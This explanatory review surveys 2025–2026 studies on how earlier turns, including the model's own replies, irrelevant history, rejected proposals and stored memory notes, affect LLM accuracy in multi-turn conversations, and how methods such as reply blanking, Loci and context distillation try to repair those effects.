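Average win rates can hide a few requests that can't be answered without an earlier reply. They also count every loss equally, whether an answer is slightly too wordy or fails to address the request. Huang and colleagues partly deal with this by reporting results for self-contained requests and follow-ups separately. They also trained a classifier to decide, for each request, whether the model should receive its earlier replies.

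The classifier uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate the probability that GPT-5 will prefer the answer generated from the full history. Its inputs include the length of the history, the type of request, and numerical representations of the current message and the conversation. The software keeps the assistant's earlier replies when the probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

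For GPT-5.2, this saved 37.7% of the tokens, and on 91.6% of turns the answers were at least as good as those with the full history. The same classifier, trained only on GPT-5.2's answers, saved 43.5% to 49.4% of the tokens on the other three models, and their answers were at least as good on 87.5% to 92.7% of turns. This suggests that the need for earlier replies depends partly on the conversation and not only on the model.

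The 91.6% is less impressive than it looks, because it counts ties as successes, and when the classifier keeps the full history, its answer can hardly be worse than the full-history answer. The answer was worse on the other 8.4% of turns. The classifier also predicted the judge's preferences poorly, with an F1 score of 0.61, and none of its inputs had a statistically significant effect on its own. It can only keep all the replies or remove them all, although keeping summaries did better than removing the replies in the main experiment.

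### Long but irrelevant history

An earlier experiment tested conversation history unrelated to the current request. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) placed up to 64,000 tokens of other material before 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The material was either open-ended chat or questions and answers on other subjects, such as law and history. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the longest histories, averaged over three runs.

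| Model | No history | Unrelated chat | Other questions, instructions only at the start | Other questions, instructions repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.5 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.4 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.6 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 51.0 |

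The largest drop, from 47.6% to 12.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, is a relative loss of 73%. Most of it probably reflects formatting errors rather than worse scientific reasoning. Each question has four options, so random guesses in the right format would score about 25%. A score of 12.8% means that many replies contained no answer the scoring software could read. Hankache and colleagues confirm that formatting was the main cause. The models often didn't follow the required format, even though all the earlier answers did.

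Repeating the instructions just before the question recovered most of the loss for five of the six models. Claude 3 Haiku had lost little to begin with. When the earlier questions were also about science, the drops were generally smaller even without the repetition, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 34.0%.

Unrelated chat still lowered scores by 3.5% to 13% in relative terms in the longest histories, even though the instructions already came right before the question. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because passages of the same length from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein* had almost no effect on most of the models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 52.0% after 64,000 tokens of the novels and 45.8% after the same amount of chat. The smaller differences are uncertain, because results varied by several points between runs.

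These histories were irrelevant to the final question, and the experimenters did not plant errors in them. Repeating the instructions restored 15.5 of the 16.9 points that GPT-4o had lost after the unrelated questions. This remedy is less effective when the history contains the model's own failed attempts at the same task. In the recap condition of Laban and colleagues, repeating the whole task restored only 17.5 of the 31.8 points that separated sharded from concatenated instructions. The tasks differ, and the recap also told the model that its answers had been wrong, but the comparison suggests that a clear final request helps more when the history is irrelevant than when it is misleading.

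## Replayed conversations with earlier replies blanked out

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier replies affect its later answers through their content or only through their length. They also blanked out replies one at a time to see which mattered. Their tests used 627 instructions from the six kinds of sharded task in the Lost in Conversation experiments.

### Five models on sharded tasks

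The first test measured how much each model's score dropped between the full instruction and the sharded task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each kind of task has equal weight in the average.

| Model | Drop from full instruction to sharded task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

The two newest models, Luna and Grok 4.5, had the smallest drops. This is weak evidence that newer models handle conversations better, because the two newest of five models would have the two smallest drops one time in ten by chance. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, also had a smaller drop than DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

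The models differ in more than age. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, low-cost model in its series, below the flagship Sol. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as its developer's smartest model at its release in July, and GitHub (2026) calls it a reasoning model. Qwen3-14B is a small open model. Only GPT-4o and Luna come from the same company. Their drops differ by 0.056, but one pair can't establish a trend.

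Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest drop. Li and colleagues conclude that a model that handles complete instructions well won't necessarily do well when information arrives gradually. The drops were large for function calls and database queries and smallest for summaries.

### What changed when every reply was blank

In the main experiment, the researchers replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again.

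Suppose a user asks for reminders for two appointments, then gives each appointment's time in a separate message. The model sets the first reminder after the first of these messages, so its last reply contains only the function call for the second. The benchmark scores only the last reply and requires both calls, so the model fails. In the replay, the earlier replies are blanked out, so the model can't see that it has already set a reminder and is more likely to write both calls.

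Replacing earlier replies with neutral placeholders raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). This is about a seventh of the average drop from full to sharded tasks, which was 0.186 for the five models. The replies may have caused more of the drop than this, because the placeholders removed useful content along with the harmful content.

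The average effect was small, but it varied widely between tasks and models. Blanking the replies raised scores on function calls by 0.223 but lowered them on Python code by 0.133. It raised the average for four models, but blanking DeepSeek V3.2's own replies lowered its average by 0.149. Since each model counts equally in the overall average, the other four must have gained about 0.07 on average.

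The result depends heavily on function calls. By the same arithmetic, the average effect over the other five tasks would be about −0.01. If models often treat earlier calls as already done, as in the reminder example, part of the gain on function calls comes from the rule that only the last reply counts. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Blanking earlier replies does harm on code, perhaps because an earlier reply may contain a mostly correct draft that the model can extend.

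On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, the totals were:

| Original result | Conversations | Right after blanking | Wrong after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 | 292 |
| Right | 1,329 | 1,134 | 195 |

Blanking out earlier replies corrected 303 wrong answers but made 195 correct answers wrong. The net gain of 108 correct answers out of 1,924 raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.1% to 74.7%.

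Some of these answers would have changed even if the model had answered again with its history intact. Such chance changes should correct about as many answers as they spoil, because the first and second attempts are equally likely to be right by luck. They therefore inflate both the 303 and the 195 but shouldn't produce a net gain, so the 5.6-point gain is better evidence of blanking's effect than the finding that it corrected half of all failures.

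### Filler of the same length

To test whether shorter histories explained the gain, Li and colleagues ran a length control that replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", repeated to match the original's length. Before seeing any results from this control, they chose 300 conversations for it, ten for each combination of model and task, and 264 were usable. In those conversations, the short placeholder raised the average score by 0.069 and the long filler by 0.068.

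Shortening the history therefore doesn't explain most of the gain. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to +0.035, so length could still account for up to about half of the gain. Both gains are larger than the 0.027 in the main experiment, which included many more conversations.

The filler matched the number of words, not tokens, and hundreds of repetitions of one word are unlike any normal reply. A model might imitate the repetition or respond to it in some other way. The control rules out a simple effect of length, but it doesn't show which part of the original replies caused the harm, because the placeholders removed the wrong answers, unsupported guesses, questions and unfinished work all at once.

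### Blanking one reply at a time

Li and colleagues call blanking a single reply "Turn Surgery." They leave everything before that reply unchanged and replay the user's later messages. The model writes a new reply to each message, and the benchmark scores the last one. The researchers can make six edited versions of a conversation with seven replies, one for each reply before the last.

The replays covered 237 conversations that had gone badly. On right-or-wrong tasks, the model had succeeded with the full instruction and failed with the sharded version. On the two graded tasks, captions and summaries, its score had dropped by at least 0.10. There were 1,440 usable edits, about six per conversation.

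In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the score, and in 100 of those, more than one did. But with each conversation counted equally, 57.6% of the edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. How far a reply was from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of blanking it (a correlation of −0.005), so a rule such as "delete the oldest replies" would not single out the harmful ones.

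The share of harmful edits looks low partly because of how the researchers chose the conversations. The 157 conversations on right-or-wrong tasks all started with a score of zero, so no edit could make them worse. All the harmful edits must have come from the 80 conversations on graded tasks, where they made up about a third of the edits.

### The missing rerun

The researchers compared each edited version with the original conversation. They do not describe a control in which the model continued from the same point with the reply left intact. Without one, it is unclear how many of the improvements came from the edit rather than from giving the model another try.

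Rerunning a step can change the result even at a temperature of zero, the setting used here. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to the way providers process requests in batches. Shah calls rerunning a step without changing anything else a "null intervention". Null interventions matter most in replays that regenerate everything after the chosen step, because an early step that had no influence can seem important when a lucky later choice caused the improvement.

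Because the conversations had gone badly, their scores were likely to rise on a second attempt, and each conversation had about six attempts. On the graded tasks, even a tiny increase counted as an improvement. If an unedited rerun scored higher than the original half the time, at least one of six independent reruns would score higher in 98% of conversations (1 − 0.5⁶). Turn Surgery found an improvement in 75 of the 80 graded conversations (94%), so chance alone could explain that result.

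The right-or-wrong tasks provide stronger evidence, since a small change in wording can't count as an improvement there. At least one edit turned failure into success in 76 of the 157 conversations (48.4%). But if an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time, six independent reruns would include at least one success in 47% of conversations. Real reruns are not independent, because some conversations are much more likely to succeed when rerun than others, so the calculation shows only that a modest success rate among reruns could explain much of the result.

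Li and colleagues checked whether some edits had repeatable effects. For 60 conversations, they took the edit with the largest effect and ran it twice more. In 43 of the 60 (71.7%), all three runs gave the same result (the edit helped, harmed or changed nothing). Picking the largest effects favours edits with lucky first runs, so other edits might behave differently. The check also repeated only the edited conversations, so an edited conversation could succeed all three times even if the original would now succeed just as often.

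Studies of AI agents show how much this baseline can vary. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied systems in which several agents work together. They restarted each failed run at a step that contained a mistake, once with the step unchanged and once with the step corrected by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of these runs that then succeeded.

| System and test | Step unchanged | Step corrected |
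|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0 | 47.2 |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0 | 42.0 |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0 | 35.8 |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0 | 51.0 |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5 | 5.8 |

The correction clearly helped in the first four rows. On GSMPlus, a set of school arithmetic problems, a researcher who ran only the corrected version would credit the correction with fixing half the failures, although most of those would have been fixed without it. In the last three rows, the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance.

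*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a low rerun rate for agents on web tasks at a temperature of zero. Up to three complete new attempts repaired at most 6.9% of 536 failures, while a single edit at a suspicious step repaired 20.1%. Neither study's rerun rate can serve as the missing baseline for Turn Surgery, because the tasks and models are different and the agents received corrections instead of blank replies. The 63.7% is therefore best read as the share of bad conversations that improved in at least one of about six edited replays, not as the share ruined by a single reply.

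### Changes inside the model

Li and colleagues also measured how the edits affected Qwen3-14B's activations. Edits that helped changed the activations at later user messages slightly more than edits to the same conversation that neither helped nor hurt. This is what one would expect if the blanked reply had been influencing how the model processed those messages.

They then put the original activations back to see whether the benefit would disappear. This seemed to undo part of the benefit on table captions, but the result was not statistically clear in a second set of conversations. The amount of attention the model gave to a reply did not predict whether blanking it would help. No internal measure worked consistently across tasks, so software cannot yet use one to choose which replies to remove.

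### Finding and repairing a misreading

Turn Surgery needs the right answer to score each replay, so it can identify a harmful reply only after the fact. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) present Loci, a system that needs only a sign of failure, such as the user rejecting a proposal. Loci keeps a list of the requirements that the assistant has inferred from the conversation and estimates which of them is wrong.

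In one example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every later proposal will be wrong. When the user rejects one, this shows that something the assistant recorded may be wrong, but not what. Starting again would remove the error along with everything the assistant had recorded correctly.

Loci considers every option that the user might want and asks which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if that option were the right one. The probability that requirement i is wrong is

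cᵢ = Σ b(x) · [1 − ℓᵢ(x)],

where the sum runs over all the options x, b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if x meets the recorded requirement and 0 if it doesn't. To calculate b(x), Loci assumes that each recorded requirement has a certain chance of being right, for example 90%. In the simplest version, an option's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each requirement it meets and by 0.1 for each one it violates.

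Suppose the assistant has recorded three requirements: the flight leaves before 6 p.m., is non-stop and costs less than $300. After the rejection, four flights remain possible. Two violate only the time requirement, one violates only the price requirement, and one violates both. The first three have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 each, and the last has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total is 0.252, so the probability that the time requirement is wrong is (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252, or about 68%. The probability is about 36% for the price requirement and zero for the non-stop requirement. These add up to more than 100% because more than one requirement may be wrong.

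Loci then deletes the most suspicious requirement if the probability that it is wrong is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise leaves the list alone. Asking adds a turn for the user, but deleting a correct requirement may add several turns later.

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a guessing game with yes-or-no questions, planting misreadings at known points. When half of the answers were open to misreading, Loci's top suspect was a real error in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for a simpler method that counts how many options each deletion would restore. With that many errors, a random choice was right 55% of the time. When the rate of misreading was 10%, Loci and the simpler method were about equal, at 51% and 50%, against 26% for a random choice. Loci's advantage therefore appears mainly when there are several errors.

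They next let Llama 3.1 8B play both the assistant and the user in its own words, so that the misreadings arose naturally. They also tested Loci on requests for hotels, restaurants and attractions, again with planted errors. The table shows the average number of turns the assistant needed after its first failure to reach the right answer.

| Method | Guessing game in free text | Hotels, restaurants and attractions |
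|---|---|---|
| Start again | 41.84 | 3.17 |
| Ask about the latest requirements first | 20.17 | 3.54 |
| Loci, always asking | 11.97 | 3.22 |
| Loci, always deleting | 11.10 | 2.13 |
| Loci, choosing between actions | 8.14 | 2.63 |

In the guessing game, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer turns than the best alternative method, depending on the subject. Starting again took a lot of work there, because the assistant had to ask many questions to recover what it had lost and could repeat its mistakes. For hotels and restaurants, a single reliable question could restore a deleted requirement, so starting again took little work and always deleting worked best. Whether to restart a chat that has gone wrong therefore depends partly on how much work the user would have to repeat.

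Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding its own misreadings. When it ranked the suspects itself, recovery in the guessing game took 21.19 turns on average, compared with 12.47 when Loci ranked them and the assistant asked the same kind of confirmation question. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the original mistake may also affect the diagnosis. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and they did not test whether a stronger model could diagnose its own errors.

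The method works best where software can list all the possible answers, as it can with flights or hotels. It would be much harder to apply to an essay or a program. The tests also assume that users answer confirmation questions correctly and never change their minds. If a user asks for an evening flight but later decides to leave in the morning, Loci may treat the rejection of an evening flight as evidence that the assistant misread the request, even though the assistant had understood it correctly.

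## Planted wrong answers, rejected proposals and changed requests

Experimenters can test whether a wrong statement in an earlier turn harms later answers by planting one and leaving the complete problem in the conversation, so the model has all it needs to find the right answer. This is a more direct test than blanking out a reply, which doesn't show whether a wrong statement in it did the harm.

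### A wrong answer presented as checked

Lin and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, using 103 school arithmetic problems. The planted answer was usually one more than the right one. In a similar problem from their training data, Ben plans to swim 30 laps a day for ten days but hurts his leg and stops after three. He has swum 90 laps, so the planted answer would be 91. The model would receive:

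1. the complete problem from the user;
2. an assistant message that gives 91 as the result of a "checked calculation";
3. a user message asking for the final answer to the original problem.

In the other version, the user gives the wrong value at the end of the message containing the problem. The user calls it a "hint" from an earlier verified calculation and tells the model to use it if it is at all consistent with the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training with a method that Lin and colleagues propose.

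| What the model receives | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| The problem and the assistant's wrong answer | 33.0 | 89.3 |
| The problem with the user's wrong hint | 63.1 | 88.3 |

Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, not how often the model gave the planted value. When the history contained the assistant's wrong answer, the original model got 67.0% of answers wrong, so it gave the planted value at most that often. It got 9.7% wrong when given the problem alone. The planted value probably accounts for most of the 57-point difference, though some of the additional wrong answers may have been other numbers.

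The assistant's claim did more damage than the user's hint, but this doesn't show that the model gives more weight to its own messages, because the two prompts were worded differently. The hint included the phrase "if it is at all consistent", which invites a check, while the request after the assistant's claim could be read as asking the model to repeat its earlier result.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made a closer comparison by placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If p_user and p_model are the shares of right final answers in the two cases, the "blind spot" is

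1 − p_model / p_user.

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, but 20% when the error is its own, its success rate falls by 75%, and this relative drop is its blind spot. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model from 2025. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same errors in a user's message. However, the model was in the middle of a reply when the error was its own and starting a new one when the error was the user's, so who made the error was not the only difference.

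Thinking removed most of this weakness. When the error was in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with thinking off and 89.4% with it on. Adding only the word "Wait" after the error raised the non-thinking score to 79.3%. The gain from thinking fits the stability of thinking models in the running-sum experiment, and suggests that Qwen3-8B might have resisted the "checked" answer much better with thinking on.

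Models often have more trouble detecting and correcting their own natural mistakes than planted errors. When Tsui presented models with their natural mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes a model would fix by checking its answer again.

### Training on answers from a clean context

The training method of Lin and colleagues teaches a model to answer from a messy conversation as it would from a single complete message. It has four steps:

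1. Qwen3-8B plays both user and assistant in a sharded arithmetic conversation. The recording stops after the last piece of the problem, before the final answer.
2. The model in training, called the student, reads this history and writes a final answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the complete problem instead. It doesn't write an answer. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates the probabilities it would give to the next token.
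4. The training software adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

(1/T) Σ D_KL( π_student(· | h, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, y₍<t₎) ),

where h is the messy history, c is the complete problem and y₍<t₎ is the student's answer before token t. Only the final answer counts. If the earlier replies counted too, the student would learn to imitate a teacher that already had facts the user hadn't yet revealed.

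Training on 6,000 such conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on sharded arithmetic from 66.0 to 82.5, and its score on complete problems stayed at 90.3. Its average sharded score rose from 36.8 to 49.7 on the five other kinds of task in the Lost in Conversation experiments, which were not used in training. The gain on summaries was only 0.8 points and could be due to chance. Results also varied by model, and Qwen3-4B gained 1.6 points on sharded arithmetic.

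The training took about 132 hours of GPU time. It slightly lowered some scores on complete instructions. For example, the score on database queries fell from 88.0 to 85.1. The method also can't correct mistakes that the teacher makes with a clean prompt, and it doesn't teach a model to ask for missing information earlier in the conversation.

Most of the gain on arithmetic is possible without training. When Lin and colleagues replaced the original model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length, its score rose to 80.6, which is strong evidence that the content of those replies had lowered it. The practical advantage of training is that the replies stay in the history for later requests that need them.

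### Proposals that the user rejects or accepts

A conversation can mislead a model even if nobody says anything false. People often consider a change and then decide against it, which leaves the rejected idea in the history. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 tasks in arithmetic, programming, database queries and function calls. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The user reveals these facts over several turns, and the experimenters add a different exchange in each condition.

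| Condition | What happens after the user gives the number of bags | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The user continues with the next fact | $300 |
| Neutral | The user asks two questions about the role of the number of bags | $300 |
| Retained | The user suggests 2 bags, then tells the model to ignore the change | $300 |
| Revised | The user suggests 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 |

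The next table gives the percentage of all 414 tasks that models got right, calculated from the scores for the four subjects. The last row covers the eight models in the main comparison.

| Model | Complete task in one message | Original | Neutral | Retained | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 34.3 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.7 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
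| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 62.1 |
| Average of eight models | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 49.9 |

A rejected proposal lowered the average by 8.1 points and an accepted one by 5.5. The neutral questions alone lowered it by 4.4, so much of the loss may come from extra discussion of any kind. All these losses are much smaller than the 36 points models lost when they received the task in pieces.

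Among the newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9 points after a rejected proposal, while Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 2 or 3, which could be chance. Sonnet 5 lost more in the Neutral condition, but only because its programming score fell from 88 to 58. The questions there were about the function's name, and it is unclear why they lowered the score so much.

The effect can occur without a long conversation or a mistake by the model. When Chen and colleagues put the task, the proposal and the rejection in a single message, average accuracy was 84.2%, 7.5 points lower than for the task alone. The text contains both "4 bags" and "2 bags", and the model has to work out which one applies. Because the message contains no false statements, software that deletes false statements from a history would leave it unchanged.

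To see whether abandoned content caused the errors, Chen and colleagues examined ten models' new errors, meaning tasks that a model got right in the Original condition and wrong in another. The rejected proposal appeared in 446 of the 748 new errors in the Retained condition (59.63%), and the replaced requirement appeared in 201 of the 649 in the Revised condition (30.97%).

In one of the clear cases, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then says the revision doesn't work. The correct difference in their earnings is $6, but GPT-5.6 Luna used the rejected rate and answered $8. Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another conversation, calculating a car payment as 20% of a paycheck after the user had changed the figure to 21%.

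The percentages are weaker evidence than the examples. An automatic check searched the whole response, including explanations and code comments, so it could count a response that mentioned the rejected value without using it. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same content appeared in right answers. They also generated each conversation from scratch, so some answers would have changed anyway. The published scores imply that about 345 answers went from wrong to right in the Retained condition, compared with 748 that went from right to wrong.

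Repeated changes of mind hurt accuracy more. On four models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, four rejected proposals lowered it by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four pairs of neutral questions. The first rejection caused 15.4 of those 20.8 points.

Chen and colleagues also trained these four models with a method similar to that of Lin and colleagues. The teacher receives the original task after a rejection and the revised task after an acceptance. Average accuracy over the four conditions rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. But accuracy rose by 13.3 points in the Original condition and by only 7.1 in the Retained condition, so the loss from a rejected proposal grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. The training seems to have improved how models combine pieces of a task more than how they handle abandoned proposals. On arithmetic with a rejected proposal, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

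### Requests that change several times

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested frontier models, with reasoning at its default setting, on three kinds of change. The user could reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. Every conversation ended with the same request as the original benchmark task, so the usual scoring still applied. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores when each kind of change occurred twice.

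| Changes during the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| New details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revised details did little harm to GPT-5.5's scores, and with 50 to 200 tasks per subject, the small differences could be due to chance. Task switches lowered its scores on arithmetic and database queries much more, possibly because the model had to drop the old goal but keep some of the facts given with it. The average losses that Chen and colleagues found after accepted changes may therefore overstate the problem for the best models.

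Some failures in these tests have causes other than losing track of the request. GPT-5.1's score on software repair fell from 72% to zero, but Tack and colleagues report that the model easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files.

Stating the complete current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. The remaining gap is only five questions out of 100, but *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also found that supplying the true final requirements improved performance without bringing it up to the single-message level. So the old material may still interfere even when a model doesn't have to work out what the user now wants.

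A model's agreement with a correction is also poor evidence that the model will carry it out. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections on programming tasks but carried out only 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and carried out 94.3%. This gap between acknowledging and acting resembles the one between recalling earlier information and applying it.

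### Errors stored in memory

Some chat applications save notes from a conversation and add them to the model's input later. An error in those notes can remain in the input after the message it came from has dropped out of the context window. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial 15-turn conversations about users' plans, preferences and routines. They planted one wrong fact in the assistant's third reply and traced it for 12 more turns.

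Suppose a user plans a trip in May, but the assistant writes June. The software may save "June" in its notes, or the user may miss the mistake and ask what to pack for June. To separate these two routes, Xiao and colleagues ran four versions of each conversation, in which the error entered through the notes, the user's next question, both or neither. They calculated the effect of the notes by subtracting the error rate when neither was wrong from the rate when only the notes were wrong.

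They used four measures at each later turn:

- memory retention: whether the stored notes contain the error;
- natural response: whether the reply to the user's next question states the error or relies on it;
- direct probe: whether the model gives the error when asked about that fact;
- error preference: how much more probable the model finds the wrong answer than the right one.

For a wrong answer e and a right answer c, with |e| and |c| tokens, error preference is

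log₂ P(e) / |e| − log₂ P(c) / |c|.

The table shows the difference between conversations with the error in both routes and those with it in neither.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural response, 1 turn later | 58.4 points | 64.2 points |
| Natural response, 12 turns later | 4.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Direct probe, 1 turn later | 94.4 points | 76.7 points |
| Error preference, 1 turn later | 2.73 bits per token | 1.65 bits per token |

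A shift of 2.73 bits means the error multiplies the per-token probability of the wrong answer, relative to the right one, by about 6.6.

After 12 turns, the error had almost disappeared from ordinary replies, but it lasted longer in the notes and in answers to direct questions. It may have faded from ordinary replies partly because the conversation had moved on. A user who returned to the trip could still get the wrong month. Errors from the notes generally lasted longer than those from the user's question.

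Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which an error had reached the notes (125 of 144 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo), so these figures don't show how often an application would save a wrong statement.

Whether an error stays in memory also depends on how the memory is designed. The error gradually faded when the software rewrote its notes after every turn, but it stayed in storage when the software saved each exchange as a separate record and retrieved the three most relevant. The comparison measured only whether the error was still stored, so it doesn't show which design led to more wrong replies.

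In a repair test on Qwen2.5-7B, Xiao and colleagues replaced parts of the conversation with their error-free versions three turns after the error. Correcting the dialogue alone reduced the error's remaining effect on direct probes by 27.5%, correcting the notes alone by 70.2%, and correcting both by 98.3%. A real application wouldn't have an error-free version of the conversation, so the test shows where the error persisted but not how software could find it.

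### When an earlier turn deserves trust

It is often reasonable for a model to use an earlier statement without checking it. If a user gives a budget of $900, the model has no better source for that figure. If the assistant looked up an exchange rate two turns ago, the model may have no way to calculate it. But the model can use one multiplication to check how many laps Ben swam, so repeating the planted 91 is a failure whoever supplied it.

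How far a model should rely on an earlier statement also depends on its source. Users have authority over what they want, so the model should follow them when they change the number of bags, but not over the result of a calculation. The model should trust an assistant's earlier answer only as far as the evidence supports it. A stored note can be the hardest to judge, because "trip in June" may not record whether the user or the assistant supplied the month. Keeping the source with each note would let a model check it against the user's own words.

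If a test plants only wrong claims, a model that ignores the history can do as well as one that checks it carefully. Researchers also need to plant correct claims, preferably on problems that the model can't always solve alone. The invented scores below show how three equally able models would differ.

| How the model treats an earlier answer | No earlier answer | Right earlier answer | Wrong earlier answer |
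|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats it | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Always ignores it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Checks it when possible | 60 | 85 | 55 |

The second model does best with wrong answers but gains nothing from right ones. Qwen3-8B could therefore have scored its 89.3% after training by checking the planted answer or by ignoring it. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this with a separate arithmetic test that added a required checkpoint to the assistant's side of the conversation. The trained model scored 82.5% with and without the checkpoint, which is some evidence that it had not just learned to disregard assistant messages. They report no score for the untrained model on that test, so it is unclear whether training changed how well the model uses a trustworthy earlier reply.
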